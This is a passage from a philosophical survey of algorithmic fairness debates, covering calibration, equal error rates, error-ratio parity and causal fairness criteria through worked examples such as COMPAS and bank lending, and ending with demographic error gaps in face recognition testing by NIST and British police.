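| 0.6 | 38 | 12 | 30 of 50 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 28 | 20 of 50 |

The labels in room K are calibrated, and both error rates are 40%, as in room B. But the people in room K have a complaint that the people in room B do not, because careful labelling would have reduced their error rates to 30% and 10%. An auditor who saw only scores and outcomes could not tell the two rooms apart. Hedden's algorithm is fair because he stipulates that the labels are exact. In real cases, people often dispute whether the labels are exact, and calibration would not reveal careless labelling.

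### Whether a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone

Supporters of calibration often say it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, whatever their group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it does not, because every person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 out of 10 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that has the trait.

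| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

A score of 8 is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her chance of having the trait is 80% if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use her race, age and sex together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability for a single case depends on which group we place it in, and we have no agreed way to choose the group.

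Jamal, a Black man aged 35, also scores 8. Calibration by race makes his score and Emily's mean the same thing only if race is the right group for both of them and nothing else about them matters. Hu adds that a general method for finding the right group would make calibration redundant, because we could look up each person's probability in that group.

A defender could claim only that a score of 8 goes with the same average risk among Black people and white people. Hu accepts this but calls it "cold comfort" to the individual. Roth and Tolbert may offer a more practical answer in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*. They distinguish the problem of finding one person's probability from that of making many predictions at once, and argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the second although they cannot solve the first. These tools would help a bank improve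 its scores, but they would not tell Emily which figure is her own probability.

Hu argues that invented cases hide the problem because they give each person only one group, a room in Hedden's case and a section in Long's, so nobody has to ask which group matters. This objection does not vindicate equal error rates, because a harmless defendant also belongs to many groups with different false positive rates. It also leaves Hedden's verdict on the coins unaffected, because there the label settles each person's chance. It does weaken his reason for treating calibration as an exception, though Hu leaves open that calibration may be justified in some other way.

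### Whether fairness requires calibration at all

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether unequal error rates are unfair depends on how people use the score. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which they define as generally requiring that a practice either leaves one group worse off than another or stems from hostility toward a group or a belief that it is inferior.

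In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a website that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Enjoying a film is worth +1, disliking it is worth −1, and not watching it is worth 0, so each should watch a film only if the chance of enjoying it is above one half. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If Bob watches a film that scores 0.6 but that he has only a 30% chance of enjoying, his expected result is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Over many films, men do worse than women, and Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination.

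Equal error rates would not prevent one sex from losing more than the other. Suppose the site recommends the same share of unsuitable films to men and women, but men have about a 10% chance of enjoying theirs and women about 40%. The expected loss is 0.8 per film for men and 0.2 for women.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk that has equal error rates for men and women. The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend face the same risk of this, so neither sex is worse off, although the label is less reliable for one of them. Loi and Heitz conclude that calibration is not required here. They also agree with Long and Hedden that equal error rates are not always required.

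The result depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend. The bank's groups A and B had equal false positive rates, but the bank wrongly refused 120 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 160 of the 1,000 in group B, so the average harm per applicant was greater in group B. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone would require a different condition, but say that it would not require calibration either.

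In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar conclusion from an ordinary hiring case. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining the necessary experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women.

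| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and the committee agrees | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified, but the committee approves them | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 162/194 = 84% | 18/66 = 27% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass, because changing the name would not change its decision. Yet its approval is much better evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. To make its approval equally good evidence for both, the committee would have to favour men over women with the same record, and few people would call that correcting a bias.

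Lippert-Rasmussen sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. He looks for a relevant difference between the two settings and finds none. For example, it does not seem to matter whether a committee or a computer reaches the same verdicts, or whether the employer is the state or a private firm. He therefore proposes to reject the claim about sentencing, at least where the lack of calibration merely reflects different base rates.

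He also uses Long's own argument to challenge calibration. An unqualified man has no reason to wish he were an unqualified woman, since the committee would have had the same 10% chance of approving him. If the absence of such a reason shows that unequal false positive rates are not unfair, it should show the same about unequal reliability. He is more confident that there is a conflict than about how to resolve it, and in the journal version, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2024), he suggests that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

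The judge's label and the committee's verdict are both yes-or-no judgments, so strictly speaking they violate predictive parity rather than calibration. Hedden had already rejected predictive parity, which the coin algorithm fails by 75% to 60%. The hiring case is a problem for calibration only if the committee has to attach probabilities to its verdicts. Calibrated probabilities would then be 84% for an approved man and 27% for an approved woman, even if their applications were identical. Hedden considers a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin has a 0.1 chance of heads in room A and a 0.3 chance in room B. The scores can be calibrated only if they depend on the room. If he had to choose, he would be inclined to keep calibration and give up the rule against using group membership. In the hiring case, that would mean marking women down for the effects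 of past discrimination.

### Substitutes for equal error rates

Several philosophers have tried to keep the appeal of comparing groups while avoiding these counterexamples. Benjamin Eva's "base rate tracking" requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences in their base rates. The coin algorithm passes because the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. Every calibrated score also passes, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

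A score can also meet Eva's requirement without being calibrated, and Eva thinks this is sometimes fair. Hu describes Eva's example of an algorithm that rates drivers by their credit history. Drivers with good credit get a risk score of 5%, but their true risk is 3.75% if they are young and 2.5% if they are old. Among drivers with bad credit, the error favours the old, and the two errors cancel out. Hu doubts that this would console an old driver with good credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the other half of Eva's requirement, that riskier groups must get higher scores, because fairness sometimes means ignoring differences in risk, as in airport screening.

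Fabian Beigang compares matched people instead of whole groups. Matching, a method from research on cause and effect, pairs each person in one group with a similar person in the other. In the doctoral thesis *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang uses matching to modify equal error rates and predictive parity so that they no longer conflict. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023), an article, addresses the same problem.

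The bank's groups C and D show how matching can help. Their false positive rates differed, at 31% and 10%, only because group C had more applicants with a score of 0.6. If we pair applicants from C with applicants from D who have the same score, we get 200 pairs at 0.6 and 500 pairs at 0.1. Among the paired applicants, both groups have a false positive rate of 15% (80/530) and a false negative rate of 29%, and 60% of refusals are correct in each group.

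Matching works only if there are similar people to pair, and in Hedden's example no coin in one room has the same chance of landing heads as any coin in the other. Someone also has to decide which similarities count. If we pair people by income, and discrimination has lowered the incomes of one group, the comparison will hide the effect of that discrimination.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, try to solve this last problem by replacing the error rates of groups with the risks that individuals face. Their principle is that nobody should face a greater risk of being misclassified because of a protected characteristic such as race. To apply it, we ask whether a person's risk would have been different if that characteristic had been different. Hedden's and Long's cases satisfy the principle, since moving a person to another room or section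 would not change their risk.

The principle also identifies unfairness in some cases where error rates are equal. In one of their examples, a jury is quicker to convict Black defendants than white defendants, but prosecutors bring weak cases against Black people and only strong cases against white people. Suppose the jury convicts 20 of 100 innocent white defendants, all of whom face strong evidence. It also convicts 30 of 100 innocent Black defendants who face equally strong evidence and 10 of another 100 who face weak evidence. The rate of false convictions is 20% for both races, but an innocent Black defendant who faces strong evidence is more likely to be convicted than an innocent white defendant who faces the same evidence.

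It is hard to decide what else would have been different if a person had belonged to another group. Di Bello and colleagues compare two algorithms that predict crime. The first uses age, in a country where Muslims happen to be younger than Christians. A Muslim would be the same age if he were a Christian, so his risk would not change and the algorithm passes. The second uses income, in a country where employers discriminate against a minority. Without that discrimination, a harmless member of the minority would probably have earned more and so been less likely to be labeled "dangerous". This algorithm fails, even though it treats everyone with the same income alike.

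Whether COMPAS passes the test depends on what else we imagine changing along with a defendant's race. If only his race were different, he would give the same answers and get the same score, because the questionnaire does not ask about race. If his schooling, job and neighbourhood changed as well, his score might be much lower. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that the narrow comparison is right for judging a procedure, while the wider one may matter for social justice. Di Bello and colleagues use the wider comparison to judge the algorithm.

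They also distinguish two kinds of evidence, which helps explain why the coins and the hiring committee seem to support opposite conclusions. Predictive evidence is a cause of the outcome, such as a coin's weighting, which helps determine how it lands. Diagnostic evidence is an effect of the outcome, such as a fingerprint left by touching a door. If the predictive evidence captures everything relevant, treating everyone alike produces calibrated scores, but the error rates may differ. If the outcome produces the same diagnostic evidence in every group, treating everyone alike produces equal error rates, but reliability varies with the base rate. The hiring committee fits the second pattern, as would a grader who recognizes A papers equally well in both of Long's sections.

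Diagnostic evidence can still mislead more often in one group. Suppose investigators look for a gun that matches a bullet from a crime scene, and members of one race own more guns because prejudice and disadvantage have left them in more violent neighbourhoods. Innocent people of that race are then more likely to own a gun that seems to match. Di Bello and colleagues think the court should give a match less weight against members of that race, which means taking race into account to make the risks of error equal.

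## Moral arguments: unequal error rates as a sign of unequal concern

Hedden's example of coins in two rooms makes it hard to believe that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but such rates could still be a sign of unfairness. Anyone who acts on predictions has to decide how bad a wrongful flag is compared with a wrongful clearance. A court that jails many harmless people of one race and releases many dangerous people of another seems to have decided this differently for each race. Several philosophers and legal scholars defend comparing error rates for this reason, or for related reasons involving neglect and past injustice.

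### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Predictive parity helps a judge decide how much to believe a flag, whichever group the defendant belongs to. But how the judge should act on the flag also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

In one of Hellman's examples, a mother finds a live bat in the house where her baby lives. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another example, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John if he is on trial for a crime, but find him liable if Bill is suing him. Her belief is the same in both cases, but the verdicts differ because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, while in a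 civil case the two mistakes are about equally bad.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula in the previous section puts the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 91%. Airport screeners have the opposite priority, because a needless search does little harm and a missed terrorist may kill people. If missing a terrorist were a million times as bad as a needless search, it would make sense to search anyone whose chance of being a terrorist was above about one in a million.

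Hellman argues that the relative weights given to false positives and false negatives should be the same for every group. A court would plainly discriminate if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not.

This is a good argument for equal thresholds, but it doesn't confine predictive parity to questions of belief. The judge in Long's example treated Black and white defendants unequally because he didn't know that the same score meant different risks. Hellman accepts that a lack of predictive parity can be unfair, depending on how the inaccuracy works. An exam that grades some men too high may be less troubling than one that grades them too low.

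### The ratio of wrongful flags to wrongful clearances

Outsiders often can't see how a system's designers weighed false positives against false negatives, so Hellman looks at the errors themselves. Her measure, "error ratio parity", requires the ratio of false positives to false negatives to be the same in each group. She reasons that we can state a rule for convicting people either as a required level of confidence or as an acceptable ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals. If two groups have different ratios, they seem to face different rules.

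These are the ratios for the original Broward data:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Wrongly cleared | 532 | 461 |
| Ratio of the two counts | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 44.8/28.0 = 1.6 | 23.5/47.7 = 0.49 |

COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two it wrongly cleared, and about three white defendants for every four it wrongly cleared. Hellman thinks the ProPublica article caused such anger because COMPAS appeared to "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen", giving only white defendants the benefit of Blackstone's principle.

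Hellman sometimes describes her measure as a ratio of counts and sometimes as a ratio of rates, and the two can give different results. The bank's groups A and B had equal error rates, so the ratio of rates is 0.8 in both. But the bank made 120 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful approvals in group A, compared with 160 and 50 in group B, so the ratio of counts is 1.2 in A and 3.2 in B. The ratio of counts also depends more on the sample. With Barenstein's correction of the Broward data, it rises to just over 2 for Black defendants and about 1.1 for white defendants, so wrongful flags outnumber wrongful clearances in both groups.

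Under either version, a system can have equal ratios and very unequal error rates. If it wrongly flags 10% of harmless people and wrongly clears 20% of dangerous people in one group, and the figures are 30% and 60% in another, the ratio of the rates is one half in both. An argument for error ratio parity is therefore not automatically an argument for equal error rates, or vice versa.

Hellman herself warns that the appearance of different rules can mislead. The bank used a threshold of 0.5 for both group C, which had a base rate of 35%, and group D, which had a base rate of 20%. Yet it made 200 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful approvals in group C, a ratio of four to one, and 80 of each in group D. Equal base rates do not guarantee equal ratios either. Groups H and J had the same base rate and the same threshold, but the bank made 40 wrongful refusals and 240 wrongful approvals in H, and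 120 of each in J.

Infra-marginality applies here too, because a threshold fixes the balance between false positives and false negatives only for people right at it, while the error totals also include everyone else.

Hellman therefore calls a gap in the ratio suggestive of unfairness, not proof of it. She thinks the gap gives us two reasons to look further when the group with more wrongful flags has suffered discrimination. One is that the data may be wrong. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state pointed out that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. Justice Brennan replied that the police might be arresting reckless young men who drove drunk while young women who did the same were "chivalrously escorted home".

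The other reason is that accurate data may reflect an earlier wrong. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board holds them longer for that reason. The board has made no factual mistake, but it disadvantages these prisoners a second time because they were abused, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

A sceptic can reply that both reasons come from the base rates and the history behind them, which we could investigate without calculating any ratio. Hellman answers that the errors show how a difference in base rates affects people. Better data cost money, and it makes sense to spend more where mistakes do more damage. That is a good reason to use the ratio to set priorities. But equal ratios would be no reason to stop investigating, since the parole board would still be compounding an injustice if childhood abuse were equally common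 in every racial group.

### Whether the decision-maker cares less about one group

Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in labour markets and on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we resent people who fail to show us goodwill. A decision-maker's attitudes to each kind of error determine her threshold, so if she cares less about one group, she will apply a different threshold to it.

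According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which stands unless the difference has an innocent explanation. Groups C and D have such an explanation, since the bank applied the same threshold to both.

The ratio can also hide unequal concern. Suppose the bank dislikes another group, L, and refuses anyone in it whose risk is above 0.25. Group L has 800 applicants, 100 with a risk of 0.3 and 700 with a risk of 0.1. The bank wrongly refuses 70 and wrongly approves 70, which is the same one-to-one ratio as in group D, but it would approve an applicant from group D with a risk of 0.3.

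In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher extends the idea of evidence to statistical criteria in general. He argues that violating one is evidence of unfairness, although none of them defines fairness. The evidence is weaker the more often a fair system would also violate the criterion. In Broward, the false positive rates differed by 21 percentage points. By Chouldechova's identity, they would still have differed by 16 points if the tool had been equally reliable for both races and had missed the same share of future arrests in each. The gap is therefore weak evidence that anyone cared less about Black defendants, but it is still a reason to ask why the recorded base rates differ.

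It is also unclear whose concern the Broward figures would measure. ProPublica, not a judge, chose the threshold and used the same one for both races. To find out whether judges cared less about Black defendants, we would need to know how they treated defendants of different races who posed the same risk.

Even unequal treatment need not come from ill will. Hinsch's *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* points out that employers may use a feature such as gender to estimate future productivity without being hostile to anyone or making a factual mistake. Babic and Johnson King's account fits best where someone sets a stricter standard for a group because its members matter less to her. Indifference can also lead a company to build a tool without checking how well it works for poor or minority users, and comparing thresholds would not reveal this indifference.

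### Predictions that could have been better

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model is unjust if its makers could improve its performance for a systematically disadvantaged group without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged groups.

For the device with 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned users, switching from the version that was most accurate on average to the one that was right for 91% of each group would cause 36 more mistakes among light-skinned users and prevent 31 among dark-skinned users. The total would rise by five, but a loss of four percentage points in accuracy for one group hardly seems disproportionate to a gain of 31 for the other. If the dark-skinned users are systematically disadvantaged, the version that is more accurate on average is probably unjust on this principle.

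Lazar and Stone would give priority to disadvantaged groups, partly to remedy past injustice and partly to avoid sustaining it. They argue that designers routinely treat advantaged people as the normal case. Exam-monitoring software, for instance, works worse for students with darker skin, partly because of how cameras handle light. They consider poor performance more serious when its cause is objectionable, and when a powerful body such as a state relies on the model.

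Under the principle, underperformance is wrong only if it is avoidable. Lazar and Stone accept that a gap matters less if it is an innocent statistical artefact, such as infra-marginality. They reply to Hedden in the same way. They agree that the coin case involves no predictive injustice, because nobody could improve the predictions, neither room has suffered injustice, and nothing depends on the result. But they think the case starts to seem more unfair if the game is repeated with benefits and burdens attached, and more unfair still if one group was already disadvantaged.

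This is a better reason to care about errors than the inequality itself. It doesn't support making predictions worse for white defendants just to close a gap. It also applies when error rates are equal. For example, if a system wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in every group, and an easy change would reduce this to 10% for a disadvantaged group without making anyone else worse off, its designers should make the change.

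The principle is hard to apply to COMPAS, because "performance" could mean several things. In the original data, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, a much smaller gap than in false positive rates. Whichever measure we choose, we would also need to know whether a better model was available. A sceptic can therefore say that the wrong is failing to make a feasible improvement, and that unequal error rates only suggest where to look for one.

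### Good risks who cannot show it

A predictive system may also misjudge people because the available evidence describes them badly. Living in a poor neighbourhood is associated with defaulting on loans and with reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Grant (2023) that poor people who are good risks therefore have trouble distinguishing themselves from others in their position, which Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". A careful borrower from a poor area may look on paper like her neighbours who default, a problem that an equally careful borrower from a rich area doesn't have.

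Grant goes further than Hellman and argues that fair procedure requires a revised form of equal error rates. In cases like lending, the revised form compares people by the risk they actually pose at the time of the decision, not by what they later do. This avoids Hedden's counterexample because each coin in rooms A and B is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, so by this standard the algorithm misclassifies nobody in either room.

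The revised version also detects the careless labelling of coins in room K. There, 12 of the 40 coins with a low chance of heads (30%) had a label above the threshold, and 22 of the 60 with a high chance (37%) had a label below it. Rooms B and K had the same error rates by the ordinary measure, but by Grant's measure only the people in room K have a complaint.

Grant's requirement is easier to defend than ordinary equal error rates but much harder to test, because nobody can see a person's true risk. An auditor can check who repaid, but a borrower who defaulted may have been a good risk who lost her job unexpectedly.

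A sceptic will also distinguish two effects of poverty. Poverty can hide the fact that someone is a good risk, and it can make her a worse risk, for example by leaving her without savings. Better evidence would help in the first case. In the second, it would only confirm the risk, and the complaint would be about the injustice that made her poor. A lender who could cheaply obtain better evidence and doesn't bother is partly responsible for the first problem but may have done nothing to cause the second.

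### Jail or services

Whether an error harms someone depends on how the prediction is used. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in 2019 that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants would be less of a concern if being labelled high-risk brought "greater access to support and opportunities" instead of jail. Grant makes a similar point, and Hellman agrees with Mayson but expects practical and political obstacles. If the services are scarce, the people with grounds for complaint may be those the system fails to flag, as in Long's example of a county that gives cash to high-risk defendants.

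Wrongful detention may also harm people other than the defendant. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Zhang, 2022) cites a 2013 study which found that detaining low- and moderate-risk defendants for even a few days was strongly correlated with more new crime, both before trial and after the case ended. A 2018 study that followed defendants for two years and accounted for their initial risk found that those held for at least three days were more likely to be arrested again than those released sooner. Zhang concludes that accuracy in predicting crime before trial is too narrow a goal, because a false positive may lead to crime later.

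Cofone and Khern-am-nuai propose making the companies that supply the tools, or in some cases the officials who use them, liable for poor classification. The burden of mistakes now falls largely on marginalized people, who have few resources and find it hard to act together. Liability would shift that burden and give the companies or officials a reason to improve classification, without requiring error rates to be equal.

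The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that we should judge a tool by its overall effect on a minority, counting both harms and benefits and including people the tool never scores. Much violent crime is between people of the same race, so detaining dangerous Black defendants may protect other Black people.

Hellman replies with the example of an exam. Of 38 well-prepared men, 22 get a C, compared with 6 of 66 well-prepared women. Unprepared men who never took the exam benefit, because they face less competition for jobs. Hellman argues that their benefit does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. She seems right, but the exam is only loosely comparable to crime. The unprepared men benefit from the exam's mistakes, whereas potential victims are protected when the court detains people who are dangerous. Huq could accept that harmless defendants have a complaint and still think a policy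 is justified if it saves enough lives.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) argue in *Evidence Without Injustice* that fairness depends on where the evidence gets its value. They compare two ways of deciding where to send police patrols. One uses past crime records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to look for suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send police more often to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches. They find the first system less fair, and think it would still seem less fair if the city equalised the two systems' false positive rates by demanding stronger evidence before acting on crime records.

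They also doubt that compounding injustice explains the difference. If segregation and bad schools have concentrated crime in certain neighbourhoods, the camera system too adds to the burdens of the people who live there.

Loi and colleagues' test is whether evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. A camera would still record who was at the scene. Past crime at a busy railway station would still predict pickpocketing, because crowds attract thieves. But past crime in a segregated neighbourhood would probably predict much less if segregation and underinvestment had never happened. Loi and colleagues think tools like COMPAS also fail the test, since they rely on facts such as prior arrests and employment.

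If evidence fails the test, that is a reason to be cautious about using it to punish people, but an extra reason to use it to help them. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in patients with diabetes. It would also work less well for them in a just society, so this evidence passes the test, even if injustice has made diabetes more common among the poor. Unstable housing may also predict poor results, but only because patients miss appointments or cannot store the drug properly, so that evidence fails the test. A hospital that learns this should offer transport or help with housing, not withhold the drug.

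It is often hard to know what would happen in a world without injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence, and they think we have it in many cases. A bigger problem is that their test rules out evidence whose predictive value depends even partly on injustice. Past convictions would probably predict some reoffending in any society, though perhaps less than they do in ours. The test needs a threshold for how much of the predictive value would have to disappear without injustice before punishment becomes objectionable.

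### Judging the prediction or the decision

Mayson's example suggests that fairness is a property of the decision made with a risk score, because the scores and errors are the same whether a high score leads to jail or to help. On this view, we can't call a score unfair until we know how someone will use it.

Lazar and Stone disagree. They accept that the justice of decisions matters more, but they think a model that performs worse for disadvantaged groups can be morally criticised whatever its effects. They give three reasons for judging predictions separately. First, officials want to justify a decision by citing the prediction behind it, which becomes circular if we judge the prediction by the decisions it leads to. Second, engineers could end up building models that produce whatever political result they favour. Third, engineers who adjust a model to bring about their idea of a just society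 may bypass the democratic process.

Zhang starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory that equality requires people to be able to relate to one another as equals, and that they need certain basic capabilities to do so. In an unjust society, pretrial detention can damage these capabilities more in Black communities than elsewhere. Zhang concludes that risk tools should give Black defendants lower scores, and that equal accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

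If detention does more harm to Black defendants, that is a reason to detain fewer of them, but it is not evidence that they are less likely to reoffend. If their risk scores are lowered for this reason, a judge who reads the scores as probabilities will be misinformed, and a judge who knows about the adjustment may reverse it. Long suggests raising the detention threshold for Black defendants instead. This would make the moral judgment public, so that voters and courts could dispute it, although Hellman thinks US law would not allow different thresholds by race.

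Lazar and Stone suggest that engineers should test a model at every threshold a reasonable decision-maker might use, and leave the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. For the bank's groups A and B, the engineers would report that the error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.35 and far apart at 0.5. The bank would then be accountable for the threshold it chose.

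## Tests with known answers: face recognition and AI-text detection

Most of the cases so far have involved forecasts, but face recognition and AI-text detection deal with facts that are already settled. Face recognition systems judge whether two photographs show the same person, and a tester who knows the people in them knows the right answer. AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a chatbot wrote a passage.

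Tests with known answers remove the usual innocent explanations for unequal error rates. Base rates can't explain a gap, because the tester decides how many matching and non-matching pairs to include from each group. The spread of risk can't easily explain it either. A defendant who stayed out of trouble may really have been a high risk, but two clear photographs of different women normally contain enough information to tell them apart, and a program that confuses them has failed to use it. So a gap in these tests usually shows that the system works worse for one group. Hedden's coin example excluded that possibility by giving every coin an exact label.

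### How a face matcher makes mistakes

A face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The predicted trait is "same person", so a false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. NIST warns that these scores are not probabilities and that a suitable threshold depends on the product and often on its version.

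Operators normally use one threshold for everyone, but *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu et al., 2024) reports that even state-of-the-art programs produce different score distributions for different groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which lists the agency's results by group, this is why false positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good. One possible cause is that the developers trained the program on too few faces from some groups.

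A small shift in the scores can have a large effect on error rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups M and N, but group N has a slightly higher mean.

| | Group M | Group N |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for two different people | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Distance from average to threshold | 4 standard deviations | 3.5 standard deviations |
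| False matches per million comparisons | 32 | 233 |

False matches are seven times as common in group N because they come from the upper tail of the curve, where a small shift multiplies the number of pairs above the threshold. Group N would need a threshold of 0.75 to have the same false positive rate as group M.

If both groups have the same share of true matches, a score of 0.72 is also weaker evidence of a match in group N than in group M. So people who want a score to mean the same thing in every group have as much reason to object as people who want equal error rates, although the two camps disagreed about COMPAS.

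The scores for two photographs of the same person may also be higher in group N. The program will then miss fewer true matches in that group but make more false ones, a pattern NIST illustrates in its slides. In that case the program may be just as good at telling the group's members apart, and the problem is that the threshold doesn't suit them.

The effect grows when police search a database, because the program compares one face with thousands. At the rates in the table, a search against 30,000 photographs of people from the same group would produce about one false match for group M and seven for group N. NIST cautions that some search programs do more than run separate comparisons, so testers have to measure search errors directly.

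### From Gender Shades to NIST's current tests

The study that made this problem famous did not test matching at all. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each by sex and skin type. These are the shares that each program got wrong:

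| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The programs' overall error rates were 6% to 12%, so a buyer looking at the average would not have suspected that two of them misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' new versions the following year, in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Such large improvements within months of bad publicity are strong evidence that much of the original gap was avoidable.

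In 2019, NIST studied face matching using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government collections. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. NIST's main result was that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates varied much less. With good photographs, false matches were generally most common among people from Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the choice of training data matters, since the result would be hard to explain if those faces were simply harder to tell apart.

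NIST still tests new algorithms as developers submit them. It now sorts people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, and compares high-quality portraits of two different people from the same group. For each algorithm, it sets a threshold that gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then reports how far each group's false match rate departs from that. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 results, the ranking of the best algorithms had changed but the gaps between groups remained.

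CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) relays an extreme example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In March 2025, even the best algorithm had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This compares two extremes among 50 groups, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap, but it shows that high overall accuracy has not eliminated the problem.

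However, slides by NIST's Patrick Grother, with results up to 2026, show broad and lasting gains in accuracy. They also list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. If an algorithm makes very few mistakes, even a large ratio between groups' error rates may affect few people.

NIST measures false negatives in a separate test, which compares airport immigration photographs with good portraits at a stricter threshold of 1 false match per 100,000. Because the two tests use different photographs and thresholds, a reader can't combine their results to tell whether an algorithm has equal error rates.

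### The British police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, which are photographs of people in detention, and make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and a face recognition program lists the custody photographs most like it.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program behind these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs from London, in roughly equal numbers by sex and across three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the test database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of the searches for people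 in the database.

A program with no threshold also returns a list of candidates when the right person is absent, so the laboratory tested two thresholds as well. At 0.8, these were the shares of searches that wrongly returned somebody:

| Person searched for | False positive rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Male | 1.5% |
| Female | 3.8% |
| Black male | 0.4% |
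| Black female | 9.9% |

The figure for Black people as a whole is misleading, because nearly all the false positives came from searches for women, and Black men had a lower rate than men or women overall. An auditor who checked only race, or only sex, would have missed where the errors were concentrated. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

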